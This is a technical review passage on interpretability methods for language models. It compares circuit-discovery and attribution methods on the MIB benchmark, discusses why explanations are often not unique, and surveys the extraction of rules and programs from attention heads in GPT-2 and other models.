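Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a single ranking of a model's parts by training, took first place in September 2026. Arora and colleagues reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead on individual combinations ranged from 46% to 343%.

They also retested the older methods and added several that use relevance rules, which gives the most direct comparison so far between the two approaches. The table shows average scores on MIB's validation set for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Compactness, a score that Arora and colleagues introduced, measures how often a circuit still ranks the original prompt's answer above the contrast prompt's, averaged over circuit sizes with more weight on small circuits.

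| Method | Type | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | Learned ranking | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Differentiable binary masking | Learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Node pruning | Learned mask | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Gradient | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Patching one component at a time | Intervention | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| RelP, ordinary gradients through attention | Relevance | 0.85 | 0.29 |
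| RelP, constant attention weights | Relevance | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching | Gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |

AttnLRP did about as well as integrated gradients while using a tenth as many backward passes, and it did better than patching each component separately. So relevance rules can pick out components that pass an intervention test. But each relevance score in this table is a coefficient from the backward pass multiplied by the component's change between the two prompts. The scores therefore depend on a contrast prompt and are not shares of the logit, so these methods are not pure flow maps.

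The choice of attention rules made a large difference. On the names task in GPT-2 small, RelP with constant attention weights had a CPR of 0.25, the same as a random ordering. With ordinary gradients through attention, it scored 1.41, about the same as AttnLRP. We would expect this from the known circuit, because the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, and constant attention weights cut off that route. In Qwen, though, both versions of RelP scored 0.25 and AttnLRP scored 1.35, so letting gradients through attention did not always raise the score.

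AttnLRP also gave a high score to head 9.6, one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues found. Matryoshka Attribution and the learned masks did the same, but integrated gradients and single-component patching ranked it among the least important parts of the model. Backup heads may explain the low patching score, since they can compensate when only 9.6 is patched. The weaker gradient methods' scores generally differed from Matryoshka Attribution's much more for MLP blocks than for attention heads.

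### How to get a high CPR

Even a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its circuits typically recover almost nothing until they include half of the model, and then faithfulness rises to 1 as the rest is added back. The region under that rise is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.25.

CPR and CMD are averaged over circuit sizes, so small circuits count for little. Circuits with between 50% and 100% of the connections make up half of the range, while those with less than 1% make up a hundredth of it. Yet a circuit that contains half of the model is hardly an explanation. Compactness uses a logarithmic scale, on which sizes from 0.1% to 1% make up a third of the range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose giving more weight to small circuits. In one of their examples, from Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking that recovers the behaviour late and then overshoots gets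 better CPR and CMD scores than one that recovers it early.

Overshooting has an even larger effect on CPR, because nothing limits how far a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution reached a CPR of 10.59 when it ranked connections. Averaged over all sizes, its circuits produced more than ten times the intact model's effect. They favor the correct name far too strongly to match GPT-2 small's behavior. CMD is always at least CPR minus 1, so these circuits would have a CMD of at least 9.59, far worse than the 0.75 of a random ordering.

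This happens because Arora and colleagues train Matryoshka Attribution to maximize the logit difference, which CPR also measures, so the method learns to leave out whatever lowers the score of the right answer. They tried other training goals on ten tasks, again with whole components. The usual version had an average CPR of 1.67 and a compactness of 0.52. With KL divergence as the training loss, CPR dropped to 0.98 and compactness stayed at 0.52. AttnLRP averaged 1.10 and 0.45 on the same tasks. Changing the training goal was therefore enough to move Matryoshka Attribution from well above AttnLRP to below it on CPR, although its circuits preserved the right answers just as well as before.

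Scoring methods on compactness instead of CPR can reverse other rankings too. When the methods ranked connections, as in the leaderboard entry, EAP-IG had an average compactness of about 0.93 and Matryoshka Attribution 0.83, even though their CPRs were 1.56 and 6.59. When they ranked single MLP neurons in Llama, differentiable binary masking had a CPR of 4.76, more than three times that of integrated gradients, but its compactness was only 0.25, compared with 0.60 for integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues found that Matryoshka Attribution could match or slightly beat integrated gradients on compactness if small circuits were drawn more often during training, though this lowered its CPR somewhat.

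Compactness counts only whether the right answer is ahead, so it misses components that strengthen or weaken that answer without changing which answer is ahead. CMD avoids both this problem and the reward for overshooting, so it is the better of MIB's two scores for judging whether a circuit behaves like the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on CMD. The leaderboard margin of 5.6 to 1.95 is good evidence that training finds combinations of parts that gradients miss, but weak evidence of how closely those combinations resemble the model's own computation.

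### The choice of replacement

The ranking of methods can also depend on the replacement value, as Seth and colleagues warn. MIB always tests circuits with contrast activations, which helps methods that use the same activations to find their circuits. With contrast activations, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 on the names task in GPT-2 small. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead and tested its circuits with contrast activations as usual, the CMD rose to 0.28, the same as for Information Flow Routes. They expected such a gap, because methods do better when the search resembles the test. However, the choice of replacement value doesn't explain all of Information Flow Routes' poor results. In Llama, EAP with average activations still had a CMD of 0.04 on the names task, while Information Flow Routes had 0.84.

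AttnLRP and expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that takes less compute, had almost identical CPRs with contrast activations (1.32 and 1.31). But Arora and colleagues found that AttnLRP did much better when zeros replaced everything outside the circuit. This fits the link between relevance and zeroing an input in a purely linear network.

### Whether the test is fair to flow maps

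A flow map credits a head that adds the same amount to the score of "Mary" on every prompt. In MIB, including that head in a circuit does not raise the benchmark score, and it uses up space that a more useful part could have filled. A flow map will therefore score worse on MIB the more faithfully it records such constant contributions.

This is fair if a researcher offers the flow map as a circuit, because the researcher is then claiming that these parts are enough to produce the behaviour. It does not test whether the map measures contributions correctly. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what matters to a field, and in theirs they openly prioritise finding mechanisms that researchers can confirm by intervention.

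Information Flow Routes was also at a disadvantage because of how Mueller and colleagues had to convert its map into circuits. The importances of the connections into any one component add up to 1, so they can't be compared across the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore started at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring connection into a component already in the circuit. This procedure adds a connection that supplies 90% of a minor head's input before one that supplies 20% of the final vector. Multiplying the importances along each path might have given a better circuit.

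One part of the benchmark scores methods against a known circuit instead of by patching. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to do the names task using a circuit they had specified. They measured how often each method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it, where guessing would give 0.5. Information Flow Routes, the contribution-based method, scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG, which did best in the main comparison. EAP scored 0.73 with contrast activations and 0.78 with averages, the reverse of their order on the names task in GPT-2 small. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations layer by layer scored highest, at 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28. These scores come from a single small model, which is not much evidence. But this is the only part of the track that checks for completeness, since in ordinary models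 nobody knows which connections a circuit has left out.

People who develop flow-based methods more often use token-removal tests, which intervene on the prompt instead of the model's parts. These tests show whether a method has found the words the answer depends on, and they don't require a contrast prompt for each task.

By this standard, Information Flow Routes is one of the better methods. It ranked words better than AttnLRP in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. None of these studies compared the two directly on MIB, but AttnLRP scored about as well as integrated gradients there, while Information Flow Routes scored just above chance. A good ranking of words evidently doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Many different routes through a model can connect the same word to the same answer, so a method can pass a token-removal test and still be wrong about every head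 between the two.

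## Whether there is one right circuit or one right flow map

A faithful circuit contains enough of a model to reproduce a behaviour. If a very different circuit reproduces it equally well, finding the first one does not show that it is the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, an OR gate with two nodes, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. Either node alone is a faithful circuit, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

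Changing one node at a time helps narrow the choice of circuit. Suppose the input is 1 and we set A to 0. The model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when we set B to 0 instead, so only the circuit with both nodes behaves like the model. It is much less clear whether any practical test can narrow the choice this far in a network with thousands of connections.

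### Every explanation of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable under the field's usual tests. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had learned XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

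Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. In the "where-then-what" approach, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for the names task. In the "what-then-where" approach, they write down a candidate algorithm and then look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. The match is perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the neurons.

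Neither strategy led to a single answer. Of all the possible circuits in the XOR network, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers interpreted these circuits by assigning each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid readings, for a total of about 45,500. For what-then-where, they tried two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

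As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

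XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit can pass by getting four answers right. A language model has far more behaviour to match, which should rule out more candidates. But the what-then-where approach still left many explanations, even though it requires interventions to have the right effects. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out.

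### Competing circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for competing circuits in GPT-2. Its method learns which connections to keep, as edge pruning does, but sets the others to zero. Training penalizes wrong answers, extra connections, and how well the rest of the model can do the task alone. After finding one circuit, the method searches again with an added penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

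On the names task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both were 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Even without the overlap penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that such competitors exist under mild assumptions. The basic reason is that choosing between two names requires only a large enough logit difference, which many sets of connections can produce. If 20 connections each add 0.5 to that difference and a circuit needs a total of 3, any six of them are enough, and there are 38,760 ways to choose six.

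They argue that these circuits are all active in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits work in isolation, because setting 96% of a model's connections to zero puts it in a state it never normally enters. Their smallest circuit, for example, has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time, but head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right name's score in the intact model. When its queries and keys receive no input, the head plausibly attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". This would solve the task by a different mechanism from the one path patching revealed.

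The intact model seems to depend on these three connections in some way. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing.

The number of competing circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran edge pruning with a loss that measured only the names task, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of the connections found in either one. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the figure was 34%. The researchers attribute the increase to connections that serve the rest of the output rather than the task. We would also expect an increase if a stricter test eliminates more of the wrong circuits.

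### When different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* introduced the term phantom specialization for circuits that seem to specialize in different inputs but turn out to be interchangeable. The researchers studied a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should then repeat the target. They made four sets of prompts, ranging from rarer to more common words, and a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

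In the largest model, the circuits ACDC found for different word frequencies overlapped by only 37% on average, which made them look specialized. But ACDC's circuits also varied when the frequency stayed the same, with only 21–27% of connections appearing in all three runs.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections common to all five sets and added those unique to one frequency. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words of that frequency and by 73 points on the others, so connections that seemed to specialize in rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Apparently, some connections are redundant, and small differences in the prompts affect which of them ACDC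 keeps.

A more lenient test would have hidden this. When the researchers kept all of the selected components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, the common core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. They recommend testing individual connections, extracting each circuit at least three times, and checking whether it works on other kinds of prompt before calling it specialized.

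The study covers one copying task in one family of models. The researchers also could not find a version of the task that the models solve by a different mechanism, so they could not check whether their tests would detect real specialization.

In other cases, the differences between circuits do seem real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that fewer than half of the transfers between variants were faithful. On the names task, all three models had pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports circuits that are not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits represent one mechanism.

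The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but a typical prompt's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task.

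### Explaining one prompt at a time

If prompts differ this much, researchers can explain a single prompt instead of a whole task. Wu and Barez call this kind of explanation a query circuit and contrast it with a capability circuit, which explains how a model performs a task across many prompts. A query circuit avoids averaging over prompts that the model may handle in different ways. However, it only has to match the model on one prompt, so more candidate circuits can meet that requirement.

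Their method uses this variety by picking the best of ten circuits, one from the original prompt and nine from paraphrases. Wu and Barez compare this to a lottery with a winning ticket, which raises the possibility that the best circuit is just a lucky selection of connections. To test this, they compared the 500-connection circuits from one names prompt and its paraphrases with a capability circuit of the same size. All of these circuits shared 66 connections, whereas random selections would have shared almost none. Another 23 were in every circuit except the one from the original prompt. The circuits therefore look like variants of one mechanism, though this is a single example.

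*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. So treating one circuit as the only explanation may be least reliable for low-confidence answers, which are the ones people most want to question.

### Many ways to divide one score

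Flow maps have a similar problem, because many rules can divide the same score. Conservation does not settle which rule to use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the αβ-rules, a family of rules for layer-wise relevance propagation that treat positive and negative contributions separately. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, they give unit $i$

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

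where $z_{ij}^{+}$ and $z_{ij}^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of what unit $i$ supplied to unit $j$. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the inputs get 4 and 0. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, they get 8 and −4. The ordinary proportional rule gives 6 and −2. Each pair adds up to 4, and nothing in the network shows which is correct.

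Researchers often choose rules according to their purpose. Jafari and colleagues list one variant for reducing noise and another for emphasizing positive contributions. Others choose by testing. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selected the most faithful combination of rules for each type of model. Testing can eliminate bad rules, but more than one combination may pass. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In one of the cell models, replacing AttnLRP's treatment of attention with constant attention weights gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two comparisons.

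The choice matters more on the names task. Chen and colleagues, who developed UNPACK, measured how much each "John" contributed to the wrong answer "John". Copying should give the second "John" positive credit, while the S-inhibition heads should counteract the copying. The table shows shares of the total positive credit. The last column is an estimate of how much of the copying the model cancelled, based on prompts with three different names.

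| Method | First "John" | Second "John" | Copying cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 43.7% | 2.1% | 89% |
| Relevance with constant attention weights | 51.9% | 26.2% | 67% |
| UNPACK | 22.2% | 7.3% | 109% |
| Information Flow Routes | 11.2% | 4.8% | undefined |

All four methods give the second "John" less credit than the first, but their estimates of how much of the copying the model cancels range from two-thirds to more than all of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known right answer and do not claim that UNPACK's figure is better.

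The UNPACK paper argues that its numbers have a definite meaning because they follow from stated assumptions about transformers, which a reader can accept or reject. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can say what a score means, but it doesn't show that the score is right. AttnLRP also has explicit rules, and they give different numbers.

UNPACK's assumptions do not fully determine its numbers either. Chen and colleagues concede that the structure of a transformer doesn't determine how to divide credit among the words a head attends to. They divide it according to what each word added to the output. Dividing it by attention weight alone would fit the same assumptions, but on 32% of names prompts it ranked the marker at the start of the text above every real word. Their choice is sensible, but they justify it by its results. Their stability tests varied the limit on cancelling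 contributions but not the equal split between query, key and value. They also checked only that the token rankings stayed good, not that the shares stayed the same.

Both approaches therefore allow more than one answer, but in different ways. Once researchers choose a contrast prompt and a measure of the output, the effect of patching one component is a fact about the model, and anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same number. These results don't determine which set of components to call the circuit. A flow method doesn't have to search for a set of components, and it gives the same map every time it is run with the same attribution rule, but even the number for a single component depends on that rule.

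### What a circuit can do without being unique

A circuit can correctly predict the results of new experiments even if other circuits explain the original data equally well. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found suggested that repeating both names would make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often, and it did. A rival circuit that fits the original prompts but predicts no increase in errors would fail this test, so new experiments can rule out some candidates even if they never leave just one.

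*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares patching scores with a model's errors in arithmetic. Sun scored every connection in Gemma 2 2B on addition problems, separately for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. The combinations fell into about five groups based on their scores. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, which suggests that the model does not treat $a+b$ and $b+a$ as the same problem. The model's accuracy on the two orders differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. This correlation doesn't prove that the different connections cause the errors. But Sun compared the scores of all connections instead of selecting a circuit, so the result doesn't depend on which circuit is the right one.

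Circuits can also help change a model. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the pronoun that fits a gender stereotype. They found ten circuits for each prompt and switched off the gender-related SAE features in the most faithful one, then separately in the least faithful one. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the most faithful circuit and 0.23 for the least faithful. Faithfulness was therefore a useful guide to where to intervene, even though each prompt had several candidate circuits.

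Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept a similar situation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a model, two circuits that do this equally well may both be acceptable.

That defence does not cover claims about what a model doesn't use. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model considered a patient's sex when recommending surgery. A faithful circuit with no feature for sex shows that the model could have reached its recommendation without that information, but another equally faithful circuit might include the feature. To find out whether the patient's sex affected the answer, the hospital would need to change it in the prompt or intervene on the feature.

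## Turning features and weights into explicit rules

An explicit rule, unlike a circuit or flow map, predicts what a model will do on inputs that researchers haven't run, including some it gets wrong. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time, to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. While trying to extract rules from it, they found within seconds that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds.

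Predictions like this are hard to get from a circuit, which usually applies to one prompt template and one length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies strings with no repeated symbols, using the same mechanism as an induction head. The symbol it needs could be anywhere in the string, so a circuit has to connect the answer to every position and must be larger for longer strings. The rule "find the earlier copy of the current symbol and output what followed it" covers strings of any length.

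Rule extraction is older than transformers. In 1996, Omlin and Giles turned recurrent networks into finite automata, which are tables that give the next state for each current state and input symbol. A recurrent network stores its memory in one vector, so they divided the space of possible vectors into a grid and treated each cell as a state. With 50 dimensions, even two intervals per dimension give $2^{50}$ cells. Weiss and colleagues avoided this by splitting a cell only when the network's behaviour required it. Neither method carries over easily to transformers, because attention can draw on every earlier word, so no vector of fixed size holds everything the model can still use. Some researchers instead trained transformers that convert directly into programs. The models in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) performed poorly on longer inputs, and their programs could still be complicated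 and unintuitive. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues continue this work with a transformer whose attention heads each learn to copy a single number from one earlier position. They chose a new design partly because overlapping features make it hard to extract programs from ordinary transformers.

### One score for what to copy, another for where to look

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from an ordinary language model, one attention head at a time. It uses two SAEs. The first splits the head's input, the residual stream, into input features, and the second splits the head's output into output features. The rules are meant to describe when an output feature fires in terms of the input features.

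Let $x_i\approx\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,d_k$ be the stream at position $i$, where $f_k(x_i)$ is the activation of input feature $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. The head's output $y_t$ at position $t$ is a weighted sum of what it copies from that position and earlier ones. An output feature reads $y_t$ through a fixed vector $u$, so it receives

$$y_tu^{\top}=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,x_iW_Vu^{\top}\approx\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,v(k),\qquad v(k)=d_kW_Vu^{\top}$$

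where $a_{ti}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $i$ and $W_V$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The value score $v(k)$ is the amount by which feature $k$ promotes the output feature, per unit of activation, when the head attends to it.

The attention weights depend on features too. As in query-key attributions, the raw score behind each weight splits into one term for each pair of features. Each term is the product of the two features' activations and

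$$s(q,k)=d_qW_{QK}d_k^{\top}$$

The attention score $s(q,k)$ measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current word draws attention to feature $k$ at an earlier one.

Query-key attributions include the activations on one prompt, but $v(k)$ and $s(q,k)$ contain only weights and feature directions, so they are the same for every prompt.

### Skip-grams, absences and counts

If both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [q] → u. The rule predicts that the output feature $u$ fires if $k$ was active earlier and $q$ is active now. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extracted three-word patterns of this form from one-layer models, with words in place of features.

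One output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small fires on "then" in "If that's his attitude, then" and "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". Its highest-scoring key feature responds to "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the query feature that attends most to that key responds to "then", with an attention score of 0.132. The product of these scores is more than twice that of the best pair with a different key. The rule [If] … [then] explains most of what the feature does. Other features need a list of alternative rules. One that fires in text about cars has the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", each with queries such as "sober", "cruise" or "seat". The list is still easy to read because each rule applies independently.

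An absence rule describes what prevents a feature from firing. It arises when the current word attends to a second key, called a distractor, that has a low or negative value score. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that fires on "com" at the end of a web address, following the rule [://] … [com]. It does not fire if "twitter" appears in the text. The table gives the scores.

| Key | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
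|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so it must suppress the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://". Suppose the head gives "://" 0.6 of its attention and the rest goes to words that contribute nothing. The output feature receives $0.6\times0.119=0.071$. If "twitter" attracts as much weight as "://", the two get 0.375 each, because attention weights must add up to one. The feature then receives $0.375\times(0.119-0.007)=0.042$, and less than a tenth of the drop comes from the negative value score. If the feature's threshold lies between 0.042 and 0.071, it no longer fires.

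Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. From those texts, this feature would seem to detect the ends of web addresses, and the exception would be easy to miss because the feature doesn't activate there.

Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over many words. Suppose $m$ words promote an output feature with a value of 1, $n$ words suppress it with a value of −1, and all of them get equal attention. The feature receives

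$$\frac{m-n}{m+n}$$

which is positive only if the first kind of word is more common. A head can also count a single kind of word if it has somewhere to put its spare attention, such as the marker at the start of the text. If the marker attracts nine times as much weight as each "games", one mention of "games" gets 0.10 of the attention, two get 0.18 and three get 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the feature fires from the third mention on.

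Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They give only a few examples of such counting rules and did not measure how common the rules are. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in attention heads that help a model track the length of a line of text, where the line break receives the spare attention.

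### How well skip-gram rules fit GPT-2 small

The number of possible feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so Friedman and colleagues first narrow the search. For each output feature, they take the 100 input features with the highest value scores as keys. For each key, they take the 100 queries with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 candidate rules. They then rank the candidates in one of two ways.

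The weight-based ranking sorts the pairs by $s(q,k)\times v(k)$ and needs no text. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each attention score by a dial $m_{qk}$ set to 1 and runs the head on a small set of examples. It ranks the pairs by the average of

$$\frac{\partial\,\sigma(y_tu^{\top})}{\partial m_{qk}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function that turns the feature's input into its activation. This is the same kind of estimate that EAP makes for connections. A pair with large weights ranks low if its two features rarely occur in the same text.

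They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each head of GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number in which it was inactive. The rules predict that a feature fires if at least one of the chosen pairs is present. Recall is the share of active cases that the rules identify, and precision is the share of their positive predictions that are correct.

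The fit improved with more rules. Some of the improvement in recall is automatic, since adding a rule to a list of alternatives can't remove a correct prediction. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall than the weight-based one with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still fit them less well. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well.

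The test was fairly easy, as they acknowledge. Random inactive texts seldom resemble the active ones, so a rule that is too broad loses little precision. For example, a list containing [://] … [com] would wrongly match a Twitter address, but the negative examples would rarely include one. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, whereas in a long document an "If" from several pages earlier would satisfy the rule for every "then". The score also measures only whether a feature fires, not how strongly.

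### Testing the exceptions

To estimate how common absence rules are, Friedman and colleagues took the best skip-gram pair for each output feature and checked for a distractor, meaning another key with a higher attention score from the same query and a negative value score. They report in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. They also report distractors for most skip-gram features overall, with the share growing in higher layers.

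These figures count potential exceptions. With 24,576 input features, some key may meet both conditions but never appear alongside the pair in real text. However, 5% to 25% of the texts that contained a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the output features were less active in those texts.

The researchers also tested the distractors by changing the input. For features in the first layer, they found the word that most strongly activates the distractor and added it one to four times to the start of texts that already contained the skip-gram. The more copies they added, the lower the average activation of the output feature. Any added word takes some attention from the others, so a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor. Still, the weights predicted the direction of the effect on texts constructed for the test, which a list of the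 feature's top examples could not have done.

### What pairs of features leave out

The attention score between two words adds up the contributions of every pair of active features, but a skip-gram rule considers only one pair. Other pairs may conflict with it. For example, the features for "then" and "If" might raise the score while their position features lower it because the words are far apart. Whether the rule holds depends on the total. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some hope that few terms matter. In the Pythia heads it examined, which help solve the names task, attention between two words generally split into fewer terms at the end of training than at the start. But that study split attention along directions computed from each head's own weights, and SAE features may not split it into so few terms.

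The method also looks for keys that both attract attention and supply what the head copies, but these can be different features. A head might attend to the previous word because of its position and copy the information that the word is an adjective. The adjective feature would then have a high value score and a position feature a high attention score, so no single key would rank highly on both.

In the first layer, each token has its own vector, so Friedman and colleagues can translate input features into words. Later layers take the results of earlier computation as input. If the model had no MLP blocks, one could substitute the rules of one layer into those of the next to get longer patterns such as [a] … [b] … [c] → d. GPT-2 small has MLP blocks, so descriptions that skip them are approximate and incomplete.

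The SAE features may also be the wrong units for describing attention. Friedman and colleagues suggest training SAEs on the query and key vectors instead. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on a head that carries information about a plural subject to the end of a phrase. For about 11% of the SAE's 1,024 features, removing that feature alone weakened the link between "plural noun" and "say a plural verb" by more than half. After comparing the features with random vectors, the paper concluded that they were not useful for explaining attention and abandoned them. It tested only one connection in detail, but the result counts against the simplest version of the suggestion.

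Even a perfect set of rules for one head could miss part of a computation. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence that language models spread attention features over several heads and sometimes several layers.

### Writing programs for heads and whole models

Another approach is to describe where a head looks with an ordinary computer program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real attention matrix $A$:

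$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

where $\hat A$ is the prediction. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two words and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is $0.8/1.2=0.67$.

They built a library of programs and chose the best one for each head, reaching a median overlap of up to 70% on simple children's stories. For 95.8% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the best programs follow simple rules, such as attending mostly to the first word.

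Hayes and colleagues could replace 30–40% of the heads' attention patterns with programs without significantly lowering the models' scores on question-answering tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in GPT-2 small, deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly half of them were gone. But the programs did better than deletion on text prediction in both GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so they capture something that those models use.

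One program per head may be too coarse. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by type of operation, excluding attention to words that the heads don't use. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Rules for features can separate these operations. The Python programs also predict only which words a head attends to, whereas a skip-gram rule includes how the attended word affects the head's output.

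Sawant and Krejčí warn that many extracted rules approximate a network's decisions without describing the computation behind them. This can happen with programs fitted to observed attention, since a different procedure could produce the same attention pattern on children's stories. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from the weights. They translate a transformer into a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The translation is exact if normalization can be treated as a linear step. They then use interventions to delete every line that the output doesn't need. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

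They tested this on small models, each trained on a single task with strings of up to 50 symbols. For eight algorithmic tasks and 14 artificial languages, at least one model also handled longer strings. They recovered a short program for all eight tasks and nine of the languages, counting a program as a success if it exactly matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. They recovered none in the six cases where the models failed on longer strings. Short programs may exist only where a model has learned a general method.

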